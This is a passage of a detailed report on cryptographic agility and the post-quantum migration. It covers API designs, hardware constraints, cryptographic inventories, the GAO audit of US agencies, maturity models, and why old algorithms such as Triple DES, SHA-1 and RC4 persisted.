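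| Provider coupling | What it must know about where the cryptography runs | Programmers build one provider into the program | The system chooses a provider for each operation |
| Decoupling mechanism | Where the remaining choices are stored | In the source code | The system works them out from context |
| Authority | Who controls those choices | Developers alone | Several departments, within company-wide minimum rules |
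| Algorithm migration | Whether a key can move to a new algorithm | Only by creating a new key with a new name | Automatically, when the policy changes |
| Provider migration | Whether a key can move to another provider | It can't | The system moves it as conditions change |

Rameshan and Messmer assessed six interfaces: PKCS#11, a standard interface to hardware security modules; the Java Cryptography Architecture (JCA), which is part of Java; AWS KMS and HashiCorp's Vault Transit, which are services that store keys and carry out operations with them; OpenSSL 3.0; and Tink. The table leaves out the decoupling mechanism, which they scored separately for each kind of coupling and never scored above 1.

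| Interface | Operations | Key creation | Provider | Authority | Algorithm migration | Provider migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKCS#11 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenSSL 3.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JCA | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tink | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AWS KMS | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Vault Transit | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

No interface is best in every column. Tink hides the algorithm most completely during operations, but its users can't replace the code that performs those operations. Vault Transit comes closest to the opposite, though its top provider score applies only to the paid enterprise edition.

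Rameshan and Messmer found three gaps that all six interfaces share. A program can't create a key by stating only what the key is for, but has to name an algorithm or a template that stands for one. None lets a security team set by policy which algorithm programs use. None has a dedicated operation for moving an existing key to a different algorithm.

Rameshan and Messmer argue that each gap is enough to prevent an agile migration, but their findings suggest a weaker conclusion. A Tink keyset can hold keys for several algorithms, so an administrator can change ciphers without touching the code that encrypts. In AWS KMS, access rules can limit the types of key that a person may create, which the researchers count as limited governance. Naming the algorithm when creating a key may also matter less than it seems, since a program that signs in 500 places may create keys in only one. The gaps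 do make migration slower and easier to get wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the scores rest on public documentation and on judgment in borderline cases, but they expect the three gaps to remain after small corrections.

### An interface that asks for a purpose

Their companion paper sets out an interface that would close the gaps. Rameshan and Messmer (2026), in *Intent-Based Cryptographic API Design for Cryptographic Agility*, derive 13 design principles from five architectural characteristics:

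- Abstraction: programs say what they need without naming an algorithm, a key format or a place to run it.
- Stability: programs keep working when algorithms, providers or policies change.
- Temporal flexibility: people can make or revise cryptographic decisions when they design a system, when they install it and while it runs.
- Separation: developers, security staff and operators each control their own part.
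- Extensibility: new algorithms and providers fit in without a redesign.

To create a key, a program names a scope, which is a group of algorithms that need the same inputs from the program. For example, standard signatures take only a message, while signatures with context also take a short text identifying the signature's purpose. The policy selects a template, an exact algorithm with all its settings, from those that fit the scope. The system then finds a provider that supports the template. Afterwards the program refers to the key only by name.

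The interface has three operations for changing a key. Rotation creates new key material for the same algorithm, transformation creates it for a different algorithm, and migration moves the key to another provider. The key's name stays the same through all three, and the system keeps the old versions. Each signature comes with a version number, so the system can check it against the right version of the key.

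Rameshan and Messmer work through the case of a program that signs audit logs. Its key starts with Ed25519ctx, an elliptic-curve signature scheme that accepts a context:

- The security team changes the policy so that new keys in this scope use ML-DSA-65.
- An administrator transforms the existing key, which becomes version 2, and the program's next signature uses ML-DSA-65.
- The team marks Ed25519ctx as forbidden, after which version 1 can check signatures but not make them.
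- The administrator moves signing to a hardware security module, which generates new key material there.

The program's code stays the same throughout, though this depends on how the program already signs. Most existing programs sign with RSA or ordinary elliptic-curve schemes and supply no context, but the paper's list of signature scopes puts ML-DSA in the group that requires one. Those programs would need new code to switch to ML-DSA unless a designer also listed it under standard signatures. The designer could then leave the context empty, since ML-DSA's context is optional.

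The system checks the policy each time a program uses a key, so a ban applies to existing keys as well as new ones. As in NIST's Triple DES example, the ban can stop new encryption and signing while still letting people decrypt old data and verify old signatures. Continuing to accept old signatures is risky, because an attacker who has broken Ed25519 can forge a signature and label it version 1. A company would have to sign the old records again before Ed25519 is broken, and then stop accepting version 1.

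The proposal scores 2 or higher on every dimension of the researchers' own framework. The only evidence for it is that score and the worked example, so nobody yet knows how well it would suit a large company's existing programs. Participants at a NIST workshop did identify a need for a common interface that bridges the existing ones, and the proposal offers one. Barker and colleagues want an industry group to develop such an interface and keep it compatible with those already in wide use.

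### Differences that reach the application

An interface can hide an algorithm's name more easily than its behaviour. Scopes handle differences in what a program must supply, but algorithms also differ in ways that a common call cannot remove.

Size is the most visible difference. Many websites keep a signed token in a browser cookie, which can usually hold about 4,096 bytes. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, or 86 characters when encoded as text. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 3,227 characters, which leaves little room for the rest of the token. The smallest signature from SLH-DSA, another post-quantum scheme, takes 10,475 characters and doesn't fit. The site's programmers would have to store the token on the server and put only a reference to it in the cookie.

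Changing an algorithm can also change a program's speed. Some processors have instructions for particular algorithms, such as Intel's for SHA-1 and SHA-256, and a program that moves to SHA-3 loses their benefit. Speed also depends on where the provider runs. In the IBM design, it can be anything from a library inside the program to a central service that performs every operation. The central service gives a company the best records and control, but each call has to cross the network. If the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, a program that checks 500 signatures one after another spends a second waiting.

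Some algorithms require the signer to keep a record of the keys it has used. LMS, a signature scheme based on hash functions, gives each signer a limited supply of one-time keys, and using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. Restoring a signing server from last week's backup could therefore cause it to reuse keys, although the same step would be harmless with RSA. OpenSSL's default provider can verify LMS signatures but not create them.

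Algorithms can also fail differently. If someone has tampered with a message encrypted under RSA with the usual padding, decryption normally returns an error. ML-KEM instead returns a secret that looks valid but doesn't match the sender's, so a program that checks only for a decryption error will continue as if the exchange had succeeded until the next step fails. Tests of the new algorithm therefore need to include damaged and oversized data as well as ordinary messages.

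### Kernels, small devices and chips

Replacing a provider is easiest in ordinary programs. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles tasks such as disk encryption and some network encryption. According to Barker and colleagues, it may offer only part of the cryptographic interface, and in many systems the algorithms are fixed once the kernel is built. They recommend components that an administrator can load into a running kernel or, failing that, cryptographic code that vendors can easily patch, sign and test.

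Embedded devices, such as industrial sensors, usually have only the few algorithms that fit in their memory. Their makers often prevent new cryptographic modules from being loaded after sale, because new modules could affect reliability or invalidate a certification. To change an algorithm, the maker must then replace the device's whole software image, which is possible only if the device can receive updates.

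Nobody can alter the functions built into an ordinary chip. This protects them from attackers, but a design error or a broken algorithm can require a new chip. A phone company can send its customers new SIM cards. The security chip in a laptop is deliberately hard to remove, so the owner may need a new laptop unless the chip accepts software upgrades. Field-programmable gate arrays are an exception, because engineers can rewire them electronically after installation. Private keys in a hardware security module never leave the device except for a secure backup to another module. A company that needs an algorithm its module doesn't support has to upgrade or replace the module and create new keys.

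The code that starts a device can be even harder to change. It checks a signature on the software it is about to load, and in many devices it contains a public key and a checking program that nobody can update. Manufacturers have a good reason to make the key permanent, because an attacker who could replace it could approve malicious software. But if a car sold in 2027 stays on the road until 2047, the signature scheme in its start-up code has to remain secure for 20 years.

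### Choosing conservatively at the start

For hardware that nobody can update, Barker and colleagues recommend that cryptographers and developers together choose the best and most conservative version of each algorithm for the device's expected lifetime. SLH-DSA is a reasonable candidate for signing start-up code. Its security depends on hash functions rather than lattices, and cryptographers have studied hash functions for decades. Its large signatures matter less here than in a cookie, because a device checks only a few of them each time it starts.

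A longer key gives a device a margin only against gradual improvements in attacks. A device built in 2000 with 2,048-bit RSA, twice NIST's minimum at the time, would still have met the higher minimum of 2013, but it wouldn't resist a large quantum computer. A conservative choice also can't correct a programming error in permanent code.

A maker could include two signature schemes that rely on different mathematics and require both signatures at every start. That takes more space, and Barker and colleagues call limited resources the most difficult obstacle to agility. They suggest designing algorithms that share components, so that one circuit can serve several. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, for example, both use the SHA-3 family of hash functions. Sharing saves space, but a fault in the shared circuit or an attack on the shared function could affect all the algorithms that use it.

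### Gateways in front of old systems

Some old systems mix their cryptography with the rest of their code, and the people who wrote them have left. For these systems, Barker and colleagues suggest a cryptographic gateway, a separate device or program that handles cryptography for them. Suppose a hospital has a scanner that can encrypt its network traffic only with Triple DES. The hospital can put one gateway beside the scanner and another beside the server that receives the images. The gateways encrypt the traffic between them with AES, so neither the scanner nor the server has to change. When AES needs replacing, the hospital updates the gateways.

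In cloud systems made up of many small services, a proxy next to each service can similarly handle its encryption. An administrator can then change the algorithms for all the services through one policy.

A gateway protects only what passes through it. An attacker who reaches the cable between the scanner and its gateway still faces only Triple DES, and images on the scanner's own disk keep whatever protection they had. If the scanner signs its images with an old algorithm and a doctor elsewhere checks the signature, wrapping the connection doesn't make the signature stronger. The gateway can add its own signature, but that proves only that the image passed through the gateway, and the doctor's software must be able to check it.

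The gateway can also fail, which disconnects the scanner and may tempt staff to bypass the gateway. A gateway that decrypts the old traffic and encrypts it again needs no second gateway at the other end, but it handles every image unencrypted, so an attacker who takes it over can read them all. A gateway is still better than leaving the scanner exposed to the whole network, provided the hospital can update the gateway more easily than the scanner.

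## Cryptographic inventories and measures of readiness

A company that wants to retire RSA has to know which of its programs, devices and suppliers use it. A cryptographic inventory records which algorithms and keys an organisation uses, where, and for what. Without one, a central ban on an algorithm will miss any program that has its own copy of the algorithm, and nobody can say when the migration is finished.

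### What an entry contains

Suppose a company's payroll program signs records with 2,048-bit RSA. To plan a replacement, the company needs to know:

- the algorithm and the key length
- the purpose, which here is signing and not encryption
- the machine that runs the program
- the department that owns it and the supplier that can change it
- how long the data need protection.

How long data must stay secret largely determines the urgency of replacing its encryption. Medical records that must stay secret for 20 years are already at risk from someone who records them in transit to decrypt later, while a price list that the company will publish next week is not.

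Many companies already have a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the packages in each product. It might show that a payroll program contains OpenSSL 4.0. But that library supports RSA, ML-DSA, SHA-1 and Triple DES, and the list doesn't show which of them the program calls, with what key length or for which data. It also leaves out algorithms built into chips. An SBOM is more useful for repairs, because it quickly shows which products contain a library with a known bug.

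A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) adds the missing detail. CycloneDX, an open format for bills of materials, can describe algorithms, keys, certificates and protocols. An entry for the payroll program, with invented names, could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "cryptographic-asset",
  "name": "RSA-2048 with SHA-256",
  "supplier": { "name": "Example Payroll Ltd" },
  "cryptoProperties": {
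    "assetType": "algorithm",
    "algorithmProperties": {
      "primitive": "signature",
      "parameterSetIdentifier": "2048",
      "cryptoFunctions": ["sign"],
      "classicalSecurityLevel": 112,
      "nistQuantumSecurityLevel": 0
    }
  },
  "evidence": {
    "occurrences": [ { "location": "payroll/sign_record.c" } ]
  },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "example:owner", "value": "Payroll department" },
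    { "name": "example:protect-until", "value": "2037" }
  ]
}
```

The two security levels mean that RSA-2048 has 112 bits of strength against ordinary computers and meets none of NIST's post-quantum categories. The owner and the date are in a free-form section, so two companies could record them under different names, and software that combines their files would have to match those names.

An inventory is also useful to an attacker because it shows where the weak algorithms are. US agencies that send their inventories to the government's cybersecurity offices may therefore identify each system only by a code, and may not include names that reveal its function or location.

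### Finding the algorithms

No single method finds every algorithm, because each one examines a different part of the system:

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning source code | Calls to cryptographic functions, with their exact location | Programs whose source the organisation doesn't have, and algorithms that a setting or a key record selects |
| Scanning finished programs | Known libraries, and tables of numbers typical of a particular cipher | Which algorithms the program uses, and code in chips or locked firmware |
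| Observing the network | The algorithms that connections use | Stored data, signed files and connections that didn't occur during the observation |
| Reading settings and certificates | Permitted algorithms, and the algorithm and key length of each certificate | Programs that ignore the settings, and keys without certificates |
| Asking suppliers | Algorithms inside closed products and cloud services | Anything the supplier doesn't know or hasn't updated |

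Agile programs are harder to scan for cryptographic algorithms than rigid ones. A scanner can identify SHA-1 from a call to a function named SHA1, but when a program calls a provider to sign with the "payroll" key, the scanner also needs the provider's key records to identify the algorithm. Those records can cover every program that uses the provider, and reading them takes far less work than searching each program.

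Network observation has a similar limit. Someone who only watches a TLS 1.3 connection can see the cipher suite and the key-exchange group, but the server encrypts its certificate. To learn which signature algorithm the certificate uses, a scanner has to open its own connection to the server. In the hospital example, a scanner placed between the two gateways would report AES and miss the Triple DES behind them.

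*Strategy for Migrating to Automated Post-Quantum Cryptography Discovery and Inventory Tools* (2024), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, examined which of the nine items that federal agencies must report for each system could be collected automatically. Tools might collect three: the algorithm with its purpose and key length, the software package it belongs to, and the operating system. People had to supply the rest, including how long the data need protection. The agency also warned that tools may not detect algorithms embedded in software packages, such as custom or government-developed programs.

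Neither CISA nor the federal inventory rules give an error rate for any method. CISA proposed a pilot that would compare the tools' findings with the cryptography that agencies already knew about. Such a comparison can also be used to estimate how many uses both methods missed. Suppose staff find 100 uses of RSA by hand, a tool finds 80, and 60 appear on both lists. The tool has found 60% of the staff's list. If it also found 60% of all uses, there are about 133 in total, and about 13 are on neither list. This estimate assumes that the two methods miss things independently. Both are likely to miss an algorithm buried in firmware, so the number on neither list is probably higher.

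### The US government's inventories

The nine reporting items come from OMB's *Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2022), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. For each system, agencies had to give:

1. its identifier
2. the harm that a breach could do (low, moderate or high)
3. a second identifier, if the system is a "high value asset"
4. each vulnerable algorithm, with its purpose and key length
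5. the software package that contains it, and the vendor
6. the operating system and version
7. who hosts the system
8. the types of data and how long they need protection
9. any other relevant notes.

The first inventories were due in May 2023, with an update every year until 2035. Agencies had to start with high-impact systems, high value assets, and other systems especially vulnerable to attack by a quantum computer, such as those with data that will still be sensitive in 2035. National security systems were exempt.

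The memorandum counts an algorithm as in use if a system could use it, even if only to support old clients. This is sensible, given the risk of downgrade attacks. But agencies must inventory only algorithms that a quantum computer would break. An agency could comply fully and still not know where it uses SHA-1 or Triple DES, so these inventories support one migration rather than agility in general. The nine items also omit the system's owner, although it may be possible to find the owner from the identifier.

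In late 2023 Nick Polk, an adviser to the government's chief information security officer, said that the civilian agencies had "a comprehensive inventory" of the public-key cryptography in their critical systems. He acknowledged that the first attempt wasn't perfect, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies take ‘most important’ first step with inventorying cryptography*.

An audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, found much less. It covered 24 major agencies from February 2024 to September 2025, and GAO published it on 6 October 2026 after issuing a confidential version a year earlier. MeriTalk's *GAO: Federal Agencies Haven't Fully Prepared for PQC Transition* and Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity* reported these results:

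| What GAO examined | Result for the 24 agencies |
|---|---|
| Inventory of vulnerable systems, in order of priority | 1 complete, 21 partial, 1 minimal, 1 missing |
| Documented process for keeping the inventory current | 23 had none |
| Automated tools for the inventory | 5 used them, 19 did not |
| Expertise in cryptography and inventories | 18 reported a lack |
| Estimate of migration costs | None complete, 21 partial, 3 missing |
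| Tests of post-quantum algorithms in the agency's own systems | None |

Most inventories left out some high value assets or high-impact systems, which agencies were supposed to list first, and some lacked accurate information about algorithms, operating systems or hosting. One department told GAO that its unclassified systems support more than 4 million endpoints (physical or virtual devices), according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*. Even one minute of manual work on each endpoint would take more than 30 people a full year, at about 2,000 working hours per person.

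Officials at 15 agencies said it was too early for automated tools, or that they were waiting for CISA to identify suitable ones. FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes another explanation from Bill Newhouse of NIST. He said agencies had to fill in a spreadsheet for the systems on their lists, which was practical for some and less so for others, and that they got no new money for the task.

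Incomplete inventories also make the government's cost estimate less reliable. OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) put the cost of migrating priority systems between 2025 and 2035 at about $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars, excluding national security systems. OMB based the figure on agencies' own estimates and described it as a rough order of magnitude. A significant part is for replacing systems that can't accept new algorithms. An agency that overlooks a system will probably leave out its cost, which would make the total too low, although the individual estimates could be too high.

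GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agencies agreed, two partly agreed, seven took no position, one rejected three of the four recommendations it received, and the Interior Department did not respond.

The audit measured work under the 2022 rules. In June 2026, OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) called for a "dynamic, continuously updated inventory of all cryptographic assets". Agencies should build it with automated tools wherever possible, combining package lists, code analysis and network scans in a central cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM). Each agency also had to submit a migration plan by 22 October naming its inventory methods and tools. Data now count as a priority if they will still be sensitive in 2030, rather than 2035 as before, so files that must stay secret until 2032 now qualify.

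The new memorandum addresses two of GAO's main findings, the lack of upkeep and the lack of automation. But software tools can't make up for the missing expertise, because somebody still has to judge which systems matter most and for how long. The memorandum also sets aside no money for the work and leaves agencies to include the cost in their budget requests.

### Whether the inventory should come first

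Tan Teik Guan, chief executive of the security company pQCee, argues in Help Net Security's *Quantum threats are already active and the defense response remains fragmented* (2026) that companies should protect high-risk systems and internet-facing data first, for example with post-quantum TLS, and work on a complete inventory afterwards. He estimates that companies outsource about 80% of their technology, so much of their cryptography belongs to suppliers. Companies' systems also change so often that a full inventory will be out of date by the time staff have installed the latest urgent patches. pQCee sells software for replacing algorithms, so it benefits if customers start with protection.

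To illustrate his point about ageing, suppose a company has 2,000 systems and 2% of them change their cryptography each month. About 430 entries will be wrong a year after the company completes its list. Stephen Hunt of HCLSoftware, also a vendor, agrees that an inventory can be "stale the next week", as FedTech reports, but he wants organisations to search continuously, ideally every day, so that they notice when a retired algorithm returns. He also advises naming one person with the authority and budget to act on the results.

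Daily automated searches can't collect everything an inventory entry needs. People must supply items such as the owner and how long the data need protection, but these usually change more slowly than software versions. An organisation could therefore scan for algorithms daily and ask owners to review the other items once a year. OMB said in 2024 that agencies must still do a manual inventory every year, because tools may not reach the whole network or work with every system.

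Tan and Hunt are partly talking about different tasks. A company can add post-quantum key exchange to its public web servers without knowing what its warehouse scanners use, because negotiation lets old clients connect as before. Waiting for a full inventory would leave traffic exposed unnecessarily. But the inventory has to be nearly complete before the company turns off an old algorithm, because any system it has overlooked may stop working.

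Even Tan's approach requires a short list of important systems and the data they handle. The federal experience suggests that this list is hard to make, since agencies were ordered to start with their most sensitive systems and most still missed some of them. Tan also advises asking each supplier for a CBOM, a schedule for its post-quantum products and an explanation of its migration plan. Organizations can send these requests immediately, and the answers may fill in much of the inventory.

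### Maturity models

An inventory shows what an organisation has to change, but not how quickly it could do so. Maturity models try to measure this by grading an organisation against a list of criteria. The best-known academic example is the Crypto-Agility Maturity Model (CAMM), which Hohm, Heinemann and Wiesmaier published in 2023. It has 25 requirements and five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Examples of requirements |
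|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not possible | None |
| 1 | Possible | The system accepts updates, and an inventory exists |
| 2 | Prepared | Cryptography is modular, and messages identify their algorithms |
| 3 | Practised | Policies, testing and a way to move between algorithms exist |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Changes are automatic and work in real time |

An organisation reaches a level only if it meets every requirement at that level and below. One that met 24 requirements but had no inventory would therefore be at level 0.

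*Practical Evaluation of the Crypto-Agility Maturity Model* describes a trial of the model on a deliberately simple case, an internal company website that employees reach through TLS. Four researchers independently judged whether the company could meet each requirement, then discussed their answers until they agreed. They concluded that the company could meet every requirement up to level 3 and that two requirements at level 4 didn't apply.

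The researchers often disagreed at first. For the requirement called "Security", only one of the four had initially chosen the answer that the group later settled on, and for "Cross-System Interoperability" none had. They disagreed because the criteria were vague. One requires "an in-depth understanding" of the system without defining it, and another requires a study showing that the system is easy to use but doesn't specify for whom. The researchers also treated the inventory requirement as automatically met because the site used TLS. GAO applied a much stricter test to federal inventories, judging them by whether they listed every priority system, so an organisation could pass the researchers' test and fail GAO's.

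They also found faults in the model's structure. Some requirements depend on each other, as "Policies" and "Security" do. Another, "Opportunistic Security", could reward a system that falls back to weaker algorithms or to no encryption. The trial involved only four people and one small system, but vague criteria seem unlikely to become clearer in a large organisation.

NIST's white paper on agility also refers to three industry models. *Maturity²* (Wolf, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) assesses all three. Two researchers discussed each model and rated it against published design principles, under which a model should state its purpose, give the same result with different assessors, and include guidance on how to improve. A senior colleague occasionally settled disagreements.

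| Model | Approach | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC, a financial industry group | Adds roles and organisational guidance to the CAMM | Names its intended users most clearly | Describes its levels even more briefly than the CAMM |
| ATIS, a telecommunications industry group | 23 metrics, intended for scales of 1 to 10 | Comes closest to measurement | Has no overall levels |
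| Deloitte, a consulting firm | Adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework | Works at several levels of detail | Explains little about cryptography |

None of the three fully met the test of reproducible results. ATIS came closest, but only five of its 23 metrics have a formula that leads to a score. Eight rely on an expert's rating with no scoring guide, and ten produce a number but have no rule for converting it to a score. For example, the time needed to introduce a new algorithm is easy to measure, but the scale defines only its endpoints, 1 for very long and 10 for short, so two assessors who both measured 18 months could give it a 3 and a 6.

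All three documents are intended to help organisations improve, but none of their grading schemes includes guidance on how to do so. They also mostly leave out the drawbacks of agility, such as extra complexity and more code for attackers to examine. An organisation that supports more algorithms could score higher and be less secure, the problem Langley described in TLS.

Wolf and colleagues question whether a single ladder suits agility. A ladder has to rank a company with an excellent inventory and rigid software against one with the opposite strengths, though neither is clearly ahead. Separate scores, like those that Rameshan and Messmer give to interfaces, would show which of the two problems a company has. Wolf and colleagues accept that their own ratings are partly subjective, and they decided not to test the models in practice because unclear criteria would have produced unclear results.

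Neither evaluation reports comparing a model's grades with the speed of a real migration, so there is no evidence yet that an organisation at level 3 replaces an algorithm faster than one at level 1. The CAMM's developers documented how they designed it and interviewed a security officer and a software architect to validate it. The three industry documents describe no validation.

Assessors could use the federal migration to properly test whether agencies with higher readiness grades replace their key-exchange algorithms sooner. They could grade the 24 agencies now and record how many months each takes. They would need to account for agency size, since a small agency may finish early because it has fewer systems.

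A company can measure its readiness more directly by replacing an algorithm in a few representative systems and recording the time taken, the failures, and any uses of the algorithm missing from the inventory. If it picks the systems at random, it can also estimate the inventory's error rate from the share of uses that were missing. The exercise costs more than a questionnaire, but another assessor could repeat it.

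## Why old algorithms stay in use for decades

The dates of past migrations show that organisations have been slow to replace algorithms, but nobody has shown that an organisation's maturity grade predicts how fast it will replace one.

| Old algorithm | Successor and its year | End of the old algorithm | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple DES | AES, 2001 | NIST disallowed it in 2024 | 23 |
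| SHA-1 | SHA-256, 2002 | NIST recommends ending all use by the end of 2030 | 28 |
| RC4 in TLS | AES suites for TLS, 2002 | The IETF banned it in 2015 | 13 |
| RSA and elliptic-curve methods | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, 2024 | NIST plans to disallow them after 2035 | 11 |

If NIST keeps to its plan for RSA and the elliptic-curve methods, the largest of these migrations will also be the quickest.

### Triple DES, SHA-1 and RC4

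In 1999 NIST approved Triple DES as a stopgap, because DES's 56-bit key had become too short and a stronger cipher wasn't ready. AES followed in 2001, but NIST didn't disallow Triple DES until 23 years later, according to Barker and colleagues.

Triple DES was easy to adopt. It encrypts each block with one DES key, decrypts it with a second and encrypts it again with a third, so manufacturers could reuse their DES circuits. Message formats stayed the same because both ciphers use 8-byte blocks. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and the result is ordinary DES, so new machines could communicate with old ones. AES has 16-byte blocks and needs its own circuits or code, so moving to it took more work.

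TLS, IPsec and S/MIME identify the cipher in use, so two updated computers could switch to AES while older ones kept using Triple DES. Payment networks were less agile. Many of them encrypt a customer's PIN in a single 8-byte block. An AES-encrypted PIN takes 16 bytes, so the cash machine, the bank and every network between them need new message formats as well as a new cipher.

The delay in replacing ciphers with 8-byte blocks left encrypted data at risk. Two encrypted blocks are likely to match after about 2^32 of them, or 34 gigabytes, and in a common mode of operation a match reveals something about the original text. A VPN running at 100 megabits a second sends that much data in about 46 minutes.

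SHA-1 has taken even longer to replace. In 2006, a year after the first sign of weakness, NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. But designers of protocols such as TLS had to keep allowing these signatures in some circumstances so that updated computers could still connect to older ones. The end-2030 deadline covers every remaining use of SHA-1, including some that are much safer than signatures. A message authentication code, for instance, doesn't fail merely because someone can find two inputs with the same hash. Part of the 25-year delay therefore reflects a reasonable choice to deal with signatures first.

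Web certificates were agile because each one identifies its signature algorithm and hash function, so a certification authority could move to SHA-256 without changing the format. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 had SHA-1 and the older MD5 built into the handshake, and an operator could stop using SHA-1 there only by moving to TLS 1.2, which appeared in 2008. Git's object names also depended on SHA-1, and Git is still dealing with the problem.

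TLS had the agility to replace RC4, the cipher used in WEP, but RC4 stayed in use for another 13 years because no one had a reason to switch it off. Servers and browsers could negotiate AES from 2002, a year after the discovery that broke WEP. Yet RC4's use on the web grew after 2011, when many sites chose it to avoid the BEAST attack on other ciphers. In 2013, researchers showed that an attacker who saw the same text encrypted many millions of times could recover parts of it. The IETF banned RC4 from TLS in February 2015.

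### The last old clients

Housley describes administrators who want better security but fear that disabling an old algorithm will leave somebody unable to connect. This fear usually keeps the old algorithm in use.

A million devices visit an online shop each day, and 0.3% of them support only an old algorithm. If the shop removes the algorithm, it loses 3,000 visitors a day, or about $550,000 a year at 50 cents of profit per visit. If it keeps the algorithm, there is a 1% chance each year that attackers exploit it and cause $100 million in damage, which is an expected $1 million a year. Most of the damage falls on customers and their banks. The shop pays a tenth of the total in fines and compensation, an expected $100,000 a year, so it makes more money by keeping the algorithm.

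| Choice | Expected yearly cost to the shop | Expected yearly cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the old algorithm | About $550,000 | Small, as most of the 3,000 can shop elsewhere |
| Keep it | $100,000 | $900,000 |

The shop keeps the algorithm, although removing it would save more in total than it costs. The owner will remove it only when the number of old devices falls to about 550 a day, because the lost profit then equals the shop's own share of the risk. If the shop had to pay for all the damage, it would have removed the algorithm at 5,500 old devices a day. If the number of old devices halves every two years, it takes more than six and a half years to fall from 5,500 to 550.

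The lost sales are also certain and show up in the accounts within a day, while the attack may never happen. The last remaining visitors are often the hardest to move, such as people with old phones or companies with equipment that nobody maintains, so the number may stop falling well before it reaches 550.

### Other causes of delay

Two groups can each have good reason to wait for the other. Browser makers put off dropping a cipher until websites have moved, and website owners see no need to move while browsers still accept it. Similarly, a manufacturer with no orders for a new algorithm has little reason to build it in, and a buyer can't order a product that doesn't exist. Going first is riskier when other equipment rejects values it doesn't recognize, because connections fail for whoever moves first.

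Long-lived certificates also keep old algorithms in use. Root certificates are often valid for 20 years or more. To retire the algorithm behind one, a certification authority has to create a new root, persuade every browser and operating system maker to add it to its list of trusted roots, and wait for the new list to reach users. Devices that get no updates, such as some televisions, will never trust the new root.

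An algorithm that a manufacturer builds into a chip or start-up code stays in use as long as the device does, unless the owner puts a gateway in front of the device.

Certification adds delay even where an update is easy. To keep faulty code out of government, US federal agencies have to use cryptographic modules that have passed NIST's validation programme, in which a laboratory tests the module and NIST reviews the results. When a vendor adds an algorithm, the new version needs validation too, and until it passes, an agency can either keep the old version, with its old algorithms, or wait. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 22 June, told NIST to revise the programme by 19 December to speed up validation.

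The last cause is that few people know how much an old algorithm is still used. Cloudflare switched on post-quantum encryption for all its customers' websites in 2022 (Cloudflare, 2026). In February 2026 it began publishing the share of its customers' origin servers that support the hybrid group X25519MLKEM768, along with a tool that tests any host (Cloudflare, 2026). Site owners could not see such figures for their own visitors until September, when Cloudflare added them to its analytics (*Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?*, 2026). Without them, an owner can't tell whether switching off the old method would cut off 0.3% of visitors or 30%, and will reasonably leave it on.

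### What has ended an algorithm's life

Housley thinks that social pressure is often necessary, such as the warning some browsers show when a site uses a deprecated algorithm. The warning gives the site's owner a reason to upgrade, because visitors now blame the site. Google used this method against SHA-1. From late 2014, its Chrome browser marked sites with long-lasting SHA-1 certificates as less than fully secure, and in early 2017 it stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities. The first sign of weakness in SHA-1 had appeared twelve years earlier, but this last stage took little more than two years.

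When companies agree to drop an old algorithm on a shared date, none of them has to go first. In September 2015 Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced together that their browsers would drop RC4 early the next year, so none had to fear losing users to a rival that still opened old sites. Chrome and Firefox dropped it in January 2016 and Microsoft's browsers in August. The browser makers later did the same with TLS 1.0 and 1.1, announcing the change in 2018 and making it in 2020. This approach depends on a few companies controlling one side of nearly every connection, which is not the case for factory equipment or cash machines.

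IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas*, a German report from December 2026, said that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will no longer trust certification authorities whose keys use the elliptic curve P-256. Visitors to a site that hasn't changed authority by then will see a full-page warning. Every TLS 1.3 implementation must support P-256 for key exchange, so a curve can be compulsory in one part of a protocol while a browser maker removes it from another.

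Governments can set deadlines in law or in rules for their own systems. NIST's decision on Triple DES bound federal agencies and gave companies that wanted to sell to them a reason to follow. Such deadlines are often weaker than a browser's refusal to accept an old algorithm. Trump's order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and agencies carry it out subject to available funds. An agency that misses the deadline keeps operating, whereas a website that Chrome rejects loses most of its visitors the same day.

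Expiry removes old certificates without anyone having to decide to remove them. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certification authorities set rules for web certificates, has cut the maximum lifetime of a website's certificate from 398 days to 200, starting on 15 March 2026. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Once authorities stop issuing certificates with an old algorithm, the last one now expires within 200 days, and from 2029 it will expire within 47.

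Shorter lifetimes also force owners to automate. A company with 500 certificates used to renew about 460 a year, which a few people could do by hand. With a 47-day limit, it will renew almost 3,900. Once renewal is automated, the company can switch to a new signature algorithm by changing one setting, provided the certificate authority offers the algorithm and visitors' software can check it. The limits don't apply to root and intermediate certificates, though, and those keep old algorithms in use longest.

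### Deadlines for the post-quantum migration

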